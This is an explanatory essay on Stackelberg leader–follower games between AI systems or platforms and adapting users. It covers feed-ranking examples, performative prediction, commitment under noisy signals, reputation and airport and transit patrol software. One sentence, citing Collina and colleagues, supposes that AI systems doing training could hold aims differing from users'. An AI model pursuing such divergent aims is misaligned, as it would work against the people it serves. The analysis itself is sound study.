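# AI Systems as Stackelberg Leaders over Adaptive Human Users

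## What it means for an AI system to lead and its users to follow

In a Stackelberg game, one player, called the leader, fixes a strategy first, and another, called the follower, sees that strategy and responds. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described this arrangement in 1934 for competing firms, and computer scientists have since applied it to security patrols, credit scoring, recommendation feeds and conversations with chatbots. An AI system that serves many people is often the leader, because its behavior is already set when a given user starts adapting to it.

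A company that runs a video feed decides how to rank clips, including how much weight to give a "like" and how much to give the seconds a viewer spends on a clip, and then deploys the rule. Viewers learn what the rule does by using the feed or hearing about it, and they change their habits. Some scroll quickly past anything they do not want more of, some open the app only at lunch, and some come to enjoy things they would never have looked for. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) cites studies of TikTok users who changed how they scrolled after learning that TikTok uses scrolling to curate their feed, and of Uber drivers who changed which rides they accepted and cancelled when Uber's algorithm changed. The paper models these interactions as a repeated game in which the platform first declares its algorithm and the user, knowing it in full, then chooses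 how to behave. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry concede that full knowledge is a strong assumption, but the order of moves is realistic.

Because the company moves first, it can choose its rule with viewers' responses in mind if it can predict how they will respond to each possible rule. Viewers may gain or lose as a result, and both outcomes can occur even in very small games.

### Von Stackelberg's two firms

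Suppose two firms sell the same bottled water, which costs nothing to produce, and the price equals 12 minus the total number of units on the market. If the first firm produces q units and the second produces r, the second earns r × (12 − q − r), which is largest when r = (12 − q)/2. That quantity is the second firm's *best response*, the action that gives a player the most given what the other player does.

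When the firms decide at the same time, each quantity has to be a best response to the other, which happens only when both produce 4 units. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16. This pair of quantities is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of simultaneously chosen strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone.

Now suppose the first firm chooses its quantity first and in public. It knows that its rival will respond to any q with (12 − q)/2, so its own profit is q × (12 − q)/2, which is largest at q = 6. The rival then produces 3 units and the price falls to 3. The leader's profit rises by 2 to 18, and the follower's falls by 7 to 9. Buyers, who take no part in the game, get more water at a lower price.

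Once the rival has settled on 3 units, the leader would earn more by cutting back to 4.5 units, for a profit of 20.25. A rival who expected this would produce more than 3 units, and both firms would return to 4 units each. The leader's advantage therefore depends on *commitment*, which means fixing a strategy that the other player can rely on and the leader cannot secretly change afterwards.

A follower can sometimes earn more than the leader. In *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, von Stengel (2010) found that when two firms are identically placed and their payoffs meet some conditions, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would have under simultaneous play. The bottled-water market is an example of the second outcome. The first is typical of firms that set prices for similar but not identical goods, where the leader keeps its price up and the follower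 earns more by slightly undercutting it.

### One small game with three outcomes

When firms choose quantities along a scale, the arithmetic can obscure the strategic interaction. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a game with only two actions on each side. The paper gives the game no real-world setting, but a video feed fits it well. The company is the leader and chooses a row, and the viewer is the follower and chooses a column. Each cell lists the company's payoff first and the viewer's second.

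| | L: a brief visit | R: a long evening |
|---|---|---|
| **U: short clips and advertisements** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D: long videos chosen for the viewer** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Watching clips for a few minutes amuses the viewer and earns the company some money. Watching them all evening earns the company much more but doesn't benefit the viewer. Long videos serve both fairly well over an evening, but they are worthless to a viewer who leaves after five minutes.

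If the two sides choose simultaneously, the company does better with U whatever the viewer does, because it earns 1 rather than 0 from a brief visit and 3 rather than 2 from a long one. The viewer can work this out and keeps the visit brief, so the outcome is (1, 1), the only Nash equilibrium. The company would earn 2 if it could get the viewer to trust it enough to stay for the evening, and the viewer would be no worse off.

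If the system commits to D, a viewer who knows that the feed will hold long videos does best to stay, and the outcome is (2, 1). Announcing D would not be enough. As Conitzer points out, a leader who has only stated an intention to play D can always gain one unit by switching back to U, whichever column the follower picks. The follower expects this and still plays L.

The company can do even better with a *mixed strategy*, a rule that chooses among actions with fixed probabilities. Suppose it commits to showing clips on a share p of evenings and long videos on the rest, in an order the viewer cannot predict. A brief visit then gives the viewer p on average, and a long evening gives 1 − p, so the viewer stays if p is below one half. While the viewer stays, the company earns an average of 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so it gains by raising p until the viewer would leave. At p = 0.49 the company gets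 2.49. At exactly one half the viewer is indifferent, and if we assume the viewer breaks the tie in the company's favour, the outcome is (2.5, 0.5).

The company's payoff of 2.5 is its *Stackelberg value* in this game, the most a leader can get by committing to one strategy when the follower best-responds. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved that in two-player games a leader who commits in this way does at least as well as in simultaneous play. The theorem gives no such guarantee for the follower, whose payoff has fallen by half here.

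The viewer knows the rule and makes no mistake, yet ends up with 0.5 instead of the 1 from simultaneous play, because the company has chosen the worst feed that the viewer will still spend an evening on. The two payoffs add up to 3 under both the pure commitment to D and the half-and-half rule, so mixing in the clips only moves half a unit from the viewer to the company. A company that gave the viewer's payoff the same weight as its own would have no reason to prefer one rule to the other. Conitzer mentions a separate line of work in which a benevolent leader, such as the owner of a shared system, steers selfish users towards a better overall result, but the general theory does not assume goodwill from the leader.

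The half-and-half rule also requires that the viewer know the probabilities but not tonight's draw. If the app labelled each evening in advance, viewers would stay on the long-video nights and leave early on the others. The average outcome would be (1.5, 1), so the company would lose its extra half unit and do worse than with plain D. Conitzer distinguishes committing to a mixed strategy from randomizing over which action to commit to, because in the latter case the follower sees the result before moving.

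### Anticipating users and merely adjusting to them

To be a leader in the full sense, a company must anticipate how its users will respond as well as move first. Many companies deploy a model, collect data on what people do, retrain the model on that data and deploy it again. They adjust to their users without anticipating them. The difference is defined precisely in the study of performative prediction, which concerns predictive models whose deployment changes what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) surveys the field. One of its examples is a navigation system that sends so many drivers down the fastest road after a concert that the road clogs and is no longer the fastest. Another is a bank whose customers learn how its model scores them and change their payment patterns accordingly.

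Write θ for a model and D(θ) for the data that people generate once that model is in use. For any model and any body of data there is a risk, meaning the average error or loss of the model on those data. The survey distinguishes two targets:

- A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest risk on the data that it itself brings about. Retraining on those data gives the same model back.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better on the data that the other model would bring about.

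The second target, the optimal model, takes into account that users would react differently to a different model. Kehrenberg and colleagues map it onto a Stackelberg game in which the deploying organisation leads by choosing a model and users follow by reacting to it. The risk at the optimal model is never higher than at a stable one, and it can be much lower.

In the feed example, the two targets lead to different choices. Suppose the company starts with long videos and viewers respond by staying all evening. An engineer who compares the feeds on these viewers will find that clips earn 3 and long videos 2, and will switch to clips. Viewers then cut their visits short. With the new data, the engineer finds that clips still earn more from brief visits, 1 against 0, so retraining stops. The feed and the viewers' habits are now best responses to each other, which makes this the Nash equilibrium,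 with payoffs (1, 1). A company that compared each feed on the audience that feed would produce would find that clips earn 1 and long videos 2, and would keep the long videos.

Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a stable model can be a good approximation to the optimal one under certain assumptions, but in general neither property implies the other. The company needs only the data a model produces to check that it is stable. To check that it is optimal, the company also needs to know how people would react to every other model it might have deployed, including models nobody has tried. How far a real AI system leads its users therefore depends partly on what its makers know about them.

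### What a user adapts

"Users adapt" can mean at least three things, and which one we mean affects what a leader can gain and how we would recognise a loss to the user.

Users may change their *actions*, for example by taking another road, keeping a visit short, or following a chatbot's advice only on small matters. Cen and colleagues give the example of an Uber driver who cancels low-paying rides after learning that the algorithm does not penalize cancellations. The driver still wants well-paid rides, but the most profitable way to get them has changed. The columns of the two-by-two game are actions of this kind.

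Users may also change the signals they send. Someone who enjoys a song may still skip it, because playing it to the end would bring a week of similar songs. A strategic user chooses behaviour partly for its effect on what the system will do later, whereas a naive user takes whatever is best at the moment. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether users behave strategically by having 750 people listen to songs on a custom-built music player in two sessions. The researchers told half of the participants that they would get personalized recommendations at the end, and the other half only that the study would use their behaviour to learn about people's music preferences. Before the second session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learns. People who read that it mainly uses "likes" and "dislikes" pressed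 those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who read that it mainly uses listening time. The researchers controlled the actual recommendations throughout, so the gap reflects what participants believed about how the algorithm learns.

Participants who expected to receive their own recommendations behaved differently on almost every measure from those who did not. This largely addresses the concern that people press a button more often after an experimenter has drawn attention to it. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they also adjust their behavior in this way on the platforms they normally use. Some keep several accounts for different moods, and some browse in a private window to keep their activity out of their profile.

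*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), a paper on research problems in recommendation, argues that users will mostly behave non-strategically, because they rarely think through how the whole system will settle and have little reason to spend effort on manipulating it. The music experiment conflicts with this view less than it seems to, since users can follow a rule of thumb, such as skipping a song to keep the feed clean, without computing an equilibrium. However, the participants in that experiment read a description of the algorithm, while users of a commercial feed have to guess how it works. The factor of 1.9 therefore measures how people act on a belief about the rule once they hold one. It doesn't measure how many users hold such a belief or whether it is correct.

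Lastly, users' *preferences* may change. A viewer who has watched a month of chess videos may come to want chess videos. *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control* (2024) includes an application to repeated recommendation, in which a person's preferences evolve with the menus they have already seen. A preference change caused by the system's behaviour is an *induced preference shift*. It differs from the other two kinds of adaptation because it changes the payoffs we use to judge the result. When viewers adapt only their actions and signals, the second number in each cell of the game stays the same, and we can say that the half-and-half rule makes them lose half of what they had. If the feed alters what they enjoy, those numbers change too, and it is no longer obvious which set we should use.

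A user's response to a model is not always clearly a signal, a change in actions or a change in tastes. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books in a household to predict a student's success. If the books stay on the shelf, the family has sent a signal, but if the children read them, the family has changed its actions and perhaps, in time, its tastes.

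### Who the leader is

So far the company has been the leader, but with a chatbot or a feed, the leader could be the model, the company that deploys it, or the training process that produced it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) reverses the roles, casting users as leaders and the recommendation algorithm as the follower. Some work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, uses the same terms for games with no user. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025), the leader is a language model that writes an answer and the follower is a second model that tries to improve on it. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), the leader supplies the scoring rule for training and the follower is the language model being trained.

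The company is the natural choice of leader when the question concerns incentives. It has revenues, can collect data on how users respond, and decides which version of a model to release. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) takes this view in a model where several AI providers face one human user. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which specifies how to continue from any point in a conversation. The paper interprets this commitment as fixing a language model's weights and deploying it. The user knows all the rules and best-responds to them. In one example, a doctor consults medical language models. Each model recommends better treatments over worse ones, other things being equal, but also favours the drugs of the firm that built or sponsored it. A doctor who knows about this bias can allow for it, and each firm has to take that into account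 when choosing its model.

The model itself can count as the leader in a narrower set of cases. A network with fixed weights is, to begin with, a strategy that somebody committed to. It becomes a strategist only if it computes a forecast of the user's reaction and its outputs depend on that forecast, as when a robot car edges forward because it predicts that the other driver will brake. Collina and colleagues mostly treat the human designers as the strategic actors, but they note that the agents doing the training could also be AI systems, with aims that differ from the user's because alignment is technically difficult.

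The training process is the least intuitive of the three because it has no plans, but it can still select the policy that a planner would have chosen. Suppose that the company running the feed starts with viewers who are used to long videos and stay all evening. It tries out rules on samples of these viewers and keeps whichever rule earns most. If each trial lasts a week, habits have no time to change. Clips earn 3 in the trial and long videos earn 2, so the company keeps the clips, and its earnings fall to 1 when viewers adapt. If each trial runs until habits have settled, clips earn 1 and long videos earn 2, so the company keeps the long videos. With the longer trial, the company ends up with the rule that a far-sighted leader would have picked of the two, although nobody has written down a model of the viewer.

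The same procedure can also select the half-and-half rule. If the trial includes a third feed that shows clips on 49 evenings out of 100, in no predictable order, that feed earns 2.49 after habits have settled, more than either of the others. The company keeps it, and its viewers get 0.51 instead of the 1 they used to get, even though no one at the company set out to take the difference.

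## When a deployed model counts as a commitment

A company that shows clips on 49 evenings out of 100 earns 2.49 only while viewers believe it will keep to that share. If they suspect that every evening will be clips, they leave early and the company earns 1. Deploying a model therefore makes a company a leader only if the deployment binds the company and users can tell what it has committed to. Game theorists have worked out how much a leader gains from such a commitment, but they disagree about how much of that gain remains when followers observe the commitment imperfectly.

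### Why a leader may want to commit to a coin toss

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The leader wins a euro from the follower if the sides match and pays the follower a euro if they differ. In the equilibrium of the simultaneous game, both players toss their coins, and on average neither wins anything. If the leader commits to heads, the follower shows tails and the leader loses a euro every time. If the leader commits to tossing the coin, the leader breaks even on average whatever the follower does. A fraud filter that checks every payment above 1,000 euros and none below is as predictable as a leader who commits to heads, since a thief who knows the rule will take 999 euros to avoid the check.

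Conitzer makes the same point with rock-paper-scissors. In games like these, where one player's gain is the other's loss, John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that committing to the best mixed strategy neither helps nor hurts.

When the players' interests partly coincide, as they do in the feed, commitment can help the leader. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that it still cannot hurt a leader who may use mixed strategies. Conitzer sketches the reasoning. If the leader commits to its own strategy from any Nash equilibrium, every action the follower used in that equilibrium is still a best response, so the leader gets at least the equilibrium payoff, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. If some other commitment is better, the leader can choose that one instead.

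The theorem covers two players, and von Stengel and Zamir found that it fails with three or more. Its guarantee still holds for a feed that serves identical viewers who do not affect one another, because this amounts to many copies of one two-player game. Drivers who use the same navigation app slow one another down, so the app's maker has no such guarantee.

### Computing the best commitment

Suppose the leader plays action i with probability p(i). Write a(i, j) for the leader's payoff and b(i, j) for the follower's when the follower plays j. Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a method in 2006 that finds the best probabilities by considering the follower's actions one at a time:

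1. Pick a follower action k. Among all the probabilities that make k a best response, find those that give the leader the most. In symbols, maximise the sum of a(i, k)p(i) over all i, subject to the sum of b(i, k)p(i) being at least the sum of b(i, j)p(i) for every other action j.
2. Do the same for every other follower action. Some actions drop out because no commitment makes them a best response.
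3. Compare the results and keep the largest.

Each step is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to maximise and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. The feed game needs two, one for each viewer response. A brief visit is the viewer's best response when p, the share of clips, is at least one half. The company then earns p, which is at most 1. A long evening is the best response when p is at most one half, and the company then earns 2 + p, which is at most 2.5. The second maximum is higher, so the best commitment is half clips and half long videos.

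Computers can solve even large linear programs quickly. Trying mixtures one by one would take far longer, because with ten actions and probabilities in whole percentage points, there are about four trillion mixtures.

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately recommends one to each player, and neither player gains by disobeying. Conitzer and Dmytro Korzhyk merged the separate programs into one and found that it has the same constraints as a correlated equilibrium, except those that ensure the leader doesn't gain by disobeying. Dropping constraints cannot lower a maximum, so a leader who commits does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium.

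All of this assumes a finite list of actions and known payoffs for the follower. A company that deploys a language model has neither, so it is more likely to approach the best commitment by running trials on users than by solving optimization problems.

### What happens when the user is indifferent

The value of 2.5 depends on what the viewer does when clips make up exactly half of the evenings, because a brief visit and a long evening are then equally good for the viewer. By convention, the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favor, and game theorists call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The convention seems harmless here because the company can cut clips to 49 percent, which lowers its payoff by only 0.01 and gives the viewer a reason to stay. Von Stengel and Zamir proved that in almost all games a leader can use such adjustments to get as close as it likes to the payoff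 it would receive under the convention.

The commitment itself is more fragile than its value. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call a best commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. They fix the follower's payoffs and draw the leader's at random from any continuous distribution. They prove that, with probability one, there is a single best commitment, and it is either pure or unstable. If the follower's payoffs are random too, a pure best commitment is also stable with probability one.

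A mixed commitment can be uniquely optimal only if it leaves the follower indifferent between two replies, since otherwise the leader could gain by shifting the probabilities a little further. Those replies would be worth the same to the leader only by coincidence. In one of the paper's worked examples, the follower has the same payoffs as the viewer in the feed game. With half clips, the company gets 0.5 instead of 2.5 if the viewer leaves early. Bulinski and colleagues also show that such losses are seldom negligible. If the leader's payoffs are spread evenly between −W and W, the chance of a mixed optimum with a loss below Δ is at most proportional to Δ/W.

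Moving slightly away from the switching point solves only part of the problem, because at 49 percent clips a viewer who leaves early loses just 0.02 while the company loses 2. A company that worries about careless or stubborn viewers might stop at 40 percent. It then earns 2.4, the viewer gets 0.6, and a viewer who leaves early loses 0.2. In this game, at least, a company has to leave viewers a larger payoff when it is less sure that they will respond precisely.

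### When users see the rule through noise

So far viewers have known the rule exactly. Suppose instead that they learn about tonight's feed from a report that is wrong with a small probability ε. Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise of this kind eliminates the first-mover advantage.

If reports can be wrong, there is no equilibrium in which the company always chooses long videos. Viewers who expect long videos would treat a report of clips as an error and stay. But if they stay whatever the report says, the company can switch to clips and earn 3 instead of 2. The only equilibrium left without randomizing is clips and brief visits, with payoffs (1, 1). Perfect reports remove the incentive to switch, because a viewer who hears of clips then knows that the company has switched, and leaves.

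Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. When the noise is small, the game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, give this equilibrium for a game with the same payoffs as the feed game. In that equilibrium, the company chooses long videos with probability 1 − ε. Viewers always stay after a good report and stay with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε) after a bad one.

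With 1 percent noise, the company chooses clips on one evening in a hundred. A report of clips is then equally likely to be true or false, so the viewer is indifferent between staying and leaving. After such a report, the viewer stays 49 percent of the time, which makes the company indifferent too. The company earns 1.99, almost the full 2. The equilibrium disappears once reports are wrong more than a quarter of the time. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, found the same threshold by computer for Bagwell's original payoffs.

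Both equilibria exist, so the dispute is about which one people would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens combined two existing theories of how rational players select an equilibrium, and arrived at the one near the Stackelberg outcome. Oechssler and Schlag instead studied large groups of leaders and followers who learn from experience, and their result was less favourable to the leader. They proved that, in finite populations where people occasionally experiment, only the outcome without commitment survives in the long run if the population is larger than 1/ε, where ε is the noise level. With 1 percent noise, that means more than 100 people on each side.

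In this model, commitment erodes because viewers no longer benefit from checking reports. While nearly every company shows long videos, viewers who always stay do slightly better than those who leave at each bad report, so more viewers stop checking. Companies that switch to clips then profit from these viewers, and viewers eventually learn to leave whatever the report says. A company that then goes back to long videos gains nothing, because viewers no longer act on the report.

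Oechssler and Schlag found one learning process that reliably favours the leader, but they consider it somewhat unrealistic because it requires people to know exactly how everyone on the other side is currently behaving. The published version, *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?* (Schlag and Oechssler, 2000), concludes that almost all the processes examined allow the outcome in which the leader has no advantage, and that many select only that outcome.

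### What students did with unreliable signals

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction with students at Humboldt University in Berlin. If the leader committed and the follower went along, the leader earned 4.80 marks and the follower 2.40. If neither did, the leader earned 3.20 and the follower 4.80. A leader who did not commit while the follower went along earned 6.40, so leaders had an incentive to cheat.

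The leader wrote a move on a sticker inside an envelope, then drew a numbered chip. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true move or the opposite one on the outside. The follower read the outside and chose a reply before opening the envelope. The main sessions had 120 students, who kept their roles for five rounds and never met the same partner twice. Another 22 played ten rounds with the least reliable signal. The table gives the number of leaders who committed.

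| Signal correct | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | not played |
| 99% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | not played |
| 90% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | not played |
| 90%, longer session | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Noise of 10 percent discouraged leaders from committing at first, much as Bagwell's argument suggests. They later became more willing to commit because followers trusted the signal. In the sessions with noise, followers who read that the leader had committed refused to go along in only 16 of 212 cases. Huck and Müller suspect that boredom partly caused the slight decline under perfect signals, since some leaders seemed to switch just for variety.

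A follow-up by Müller, *The quality of the signal matters*, found that signal quality explained these results, not merely the followers' knowledge that someone else had moved first.

The experiment is good evidence that people do not reason their way to Bagwell's conclusion, but weaker evidence against the slow erosion that Oechssler and Schlag describe, which could take far longer than ten rounds. Unlike users of an app, the students learned the leader's true move after every round, and only chance could make the signal wrong. A company writes the description of its own product. If users take that description at face value, the company can commit honestly, but it can also mislead them more easily.

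Checking a description also takes effort, and theory suggests that even a little effort can remove the value of commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if followers must make a small effort to observe the leader's move, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if nobody could observe it. A viewer who is sure of finding long videos has no reason to check, so the company expects no checks and has no reason to show them. The value of commitment returns if followers choose imperfectly, as in quantal response, a model in which better actions are more likely but not certain.

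### Reputation as a substitute for a binding promise

A company that has made no binding commitment may still behave as if it had, because users remember its past behavior. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied a long-lived player who meets a series of short-lived ones. If the short-lived players see some chance, however small, that the long-lived player always plays the pure strategy it would most like to commit to, then the long-lived player's payoff in every Nash equilibrium exceeds a bound. This bound approaches the payoff from that commitment as the long-lived player becomes more patient.

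In the feed game, suppose viewers initially see a 1 percent chance that the company is reliable, meaning that it shows long videos every evening. Each viewer cares only about tonight and leaves early only if long videos seem less than 50 percent likely. If long videos appear when viewers thought them that unlikely, Bayes' rule more than doubles the probability that the company is reliable. Six such evenings raise that probability from 1 percent to above 50 percent, and from then on viewers stay.

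A company that simply shows long videos every evening therefore loses at most six evenings. If it values each evening at 99 percent of the one before, its average payoff is at least 1.88, compared with 2 with a binding commitment and 1 without one. The theorem doesn't guarantee the 2.5 from the half-and-half rule, because it concerns commitment to a pure strategy.

Several things can stop a reputation from forming. Levine and Fudenberg point out that their result needs modifying when different strategies look the same to the other side. If a viewer leaves after five minutes without finding out what the rest of the evening held, the company's good behaviour doesn't improve its reputation with that viewer. Users may also leave permanently. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies games that players can end early, and finds that play may stop before the long-lived player has had time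 to build a reputation. For example, a viewer might delete the app after two disappointing evenings and never see whether later ones would have been better.

Slow detection is a different problem because it can make cheating profitable even for a patient company. Suppose a trusted company switches to clips, earning 3 an evening until viewers notice and 1 an evening after that. With the same 99 percent valuation, the switch is profitable if viewers take at least 69 evenings to notice.

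### What binds a company that runs a model

Collina and colleagues treat a provider's commitment as fixing a model's weights and deploying it. That fits best when users download the weights, because the developer cannot then alter their copies. A company that hosts a chatbot can keep the weights fixed and still change how the product behaves. It can rewrite the hidden instructions that precede each conversation, adjust the output filters, or send some questions to a cheaper model under the same product name. Users can respond to the new rule if the company announces such changes. Otherwise they keep responding to the old one, and the company can collect the payoff of 3 until they notice.

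Published rules for a model's behaviour help because users can check the model against them. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, and it combines general principles with firm rules.

Such a document has two weaknesses as a commitment. First, it describes what the company intends, which training may not fully achieve, so users receive something like Bagwell's noisy report without knowing how large ε is. Second, it leaves much open to interpretation. One clear example can prove that a model broke a firm rule, but users will find it much harder to agree that a model fell short of a general principle.

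Rules that leave some discretion can still be very valuable. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Commitment*, model a leader who first publicly rules out some actions and later chooses freely among the rest. Their example is a fishing company whose rivals can count the boats it sends out. The number of boats limits the catch but does not determine it.

A feed company could likewise promise that clips will never exceed 40 percent of evenings. Viewers would expect it to reach the limit, since clips always earn more, but they would still stay. The company would earn 2.4, and the viewers' payoff would be 0.6. A limit of 60 percent would be worse for the company than no limit. Viewers would again expect the maximum but would leave early, and the company would earn 0.6 instead of 1. A limit therefore helps the company only if users would stay even under the worst behaviour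 it permits.

Bizzotto and colleagues show that a leader never does worse than in simultaneous play if its options divide its actions into separate, unbroken ranges, but that it can do worse with other sets of options. They also find that, in a standard model of two competing firms, some form of partial commitment is better for consumers than full commitment or none.

Users usually observe only part of what a system does. They can see a chatbot refuse a request, for example, but not why it recommended one hotel over another. In *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, Conitzer (2016) studies games in which followers can observe some aspects of the leader's behaviour but not others. The paper starts from security patrols, where theorists justify the leader–follower model by assuming that an attacker can watch the guards repeatedly and learn how often they visit each place. When nobody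 can observe the actions, Conitzer writes, Nash equilibrium is arguably the more natural prediction. A company may therefore have a leader's commitment only in the behaviour its users can observe.

A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups, make it even harder to say whether a deployed model counts as a commitment. Users who can't tell which version they have can respond only to the average of the versions, much as viewers respond to a share of clips. If they can tell, they respond to the version in front of them, and the company loses whatever it gained by mixing. Constant testing also makes what users learn go out of date sooner, because the version they are used to may be gone next month.

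The company can read the share of clips from its own settings, but a single viewer has to estimate it from experience. Whether staying is worthwhile depends on whether the share is 49 or 51 percent. To estimate it to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence, a viewer would need about 9,600 evenings, or 26 years.

If the company drew each feed independently by the same rule, ten thousand viewers could work out the share of clips after one evening by comparing notes. A system that remembers its users can still follow a fixed rule, since a rule may prescribe a different response to every history. But viewers who compared notes would then learn only the average share, and someone who gets more clips than average could not learn that from what other people saw.

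## What airport and wildlife patrols showed about predicting human followers

To choose a good commitment, a leader has to predict how the follower will respond. Since 2007, police officers, coast guards and park rangers have used software that makes such predictions about terrorists, fare evaders and poachers.

### One guard and two terminals

In a security game, a defender has too few guards to protect every target. The defender commits to a coverage probability for each target, the chance that a guard is there at any given time. The attacker observes these probabilities, but not where the guards are today, and picks a target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) gives each target four payoffs and requires only that guarding a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

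Suppose one guard protects two airport terminals with these payoffs:

| | Attacker, no guard | Attacker, guard present | Defender, no guard | Defender, guard present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main terminal | 5 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| Side terminal | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Let c be the share of time the guard spends at the main terminal. The attacker gets 5(1 − c) − c = 5 − 6c on average from attacking the main terminal and c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1 from attacking the side terminal. These are equal at c = 0.75. Below that, the attacker picks the main terminal and the defender loses 10(1 − c), so more coverage there helps. Above it, the attacker picks the side terminal and the defender loses 2c, so more coverage of the main terminal hurts. The defender's best commitment is therefore 75 percent, with a loss of 1.5 if the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour. The defender would lose 2 if the guard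 never left the main terminal, and 5 if the guard chose a terminal by coin toss each day.

Attackers may be unable to watch the guards, or may not bother to. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that this often makes no difference to the defender's choice. If a guard who can cover several targets on one shift can also cover just some of them, every one of the defender's Stackelberg strategies is also a Nash strategy. In the terminal game, for example, 75 percent is right whether or not the attacker is watching. Air marshals may not meet the condition, because a marshal who flies out also has to fly back, but exceptions were very rare in the games Korzhyk and colleagues tested by computer. Exceptions became common when one attacker could strike several targets at once.

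In the feed game the two strategies differ, so a feed company has more to lose than an airport if it wrongly assumes that people know its rule.

### Airports, flights and ports

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR in 2007 to randomize checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in the terminals. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020), a review of such projects by some of their developers, reports that police seized significantly more guns and drugs after the program was introduced and used it for another ten years. This is weak evidence that the program prevented attacks, because attacks are too rare for their number to show an effect and seizures could have risen for other reasons.

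IRIS has assigned US air marshals to flights since 2009. Perrault and colleagues write that the Transportation Security Administration evaluated it independently and found it useful, but they give no figures, and the agency is the marshals' parent organisation.

The evidence is more detailed for PROTECT, which began scheduling Coast Guard patrols in the Port of Boston in April 2011. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez et al., 2013) compares patrol records from before and after PROTECT. When people made the schedules, one day of the week had few patrols, another had a spike, and crews did not visit the most valuable targets consistently. Under PROTECT, the quiet day disappeared and visits to valuable targets became steadier. A Coast Guard team that plays the part of terrorists also judged that deterrence had improved.

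Crews had no documented reports of illicit activity before the change, but they made some afterward without additional boats. However, the mock attackers had also taught crews to patrol better, and An and colleagues credit both the change and this teaching. The records show that patrols became harder to predict, but not how any real attacker responded.

One user pointed out that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. during a 60-day test, and asked whether the program was faulty. If each day's patrol is equally likely to start at any of 24 hours, about two hours will go unused in 60 days by chance. An attacker who watched the port for two months could have made the same mistake and assumed that patrols never started at those hours.

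### What the Los Angeles fare checks tested

Kraus (2016) writes in *Human-Agent Decision-making* that researchers had truly evaluated only one of these programs in the field. That program was TRUSTS, a system for checking tickets on Los Angeles trains, which she helped to evaluate. Passengers needed a ticket but did not pass through gates, so officers checked tickets on trains and in stations. Fare evasion is common, and experimenting with it carries little risk.

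The first version failed because officers often could not keep to its fixed timetable. In four of five trials, an interruption, such as having to write a citation, made them miss their next train. The developers then replaced the timetable with a rule that gives the next move from any station at any time, and put it on a smartphone.

Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, tested the new version on the Blue line on 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Two officers followed game-theoretic schedules on 11 days and schedules that chose every move uniformly at random on the other 10, without knowing which kind they had. If a location seemed unpromising, they could move elsewhere and request a new schedule from there. They did this on eight of the ten days with random schedules and never with the game-theoretic ones,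 so the test compared game-theoretic patrols with random patrols that the officers had improved with their own judgement.

| Average per 30 minutes | Game-theoretic | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Warnings, citations and arrests | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Share of checked passengers caught | 16.0% | 15.7% |

The officers caught 63 percent more people with the game-theoretic schedules, but they also checked 59 percent more passengers. Almost all of the gain came from sending officers where there were more riders. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that they had no time to test the obvious alternative of keeping officers at the busiest places. They expect riders would eventually learn where the officers stood and avoid paying elsewhere.

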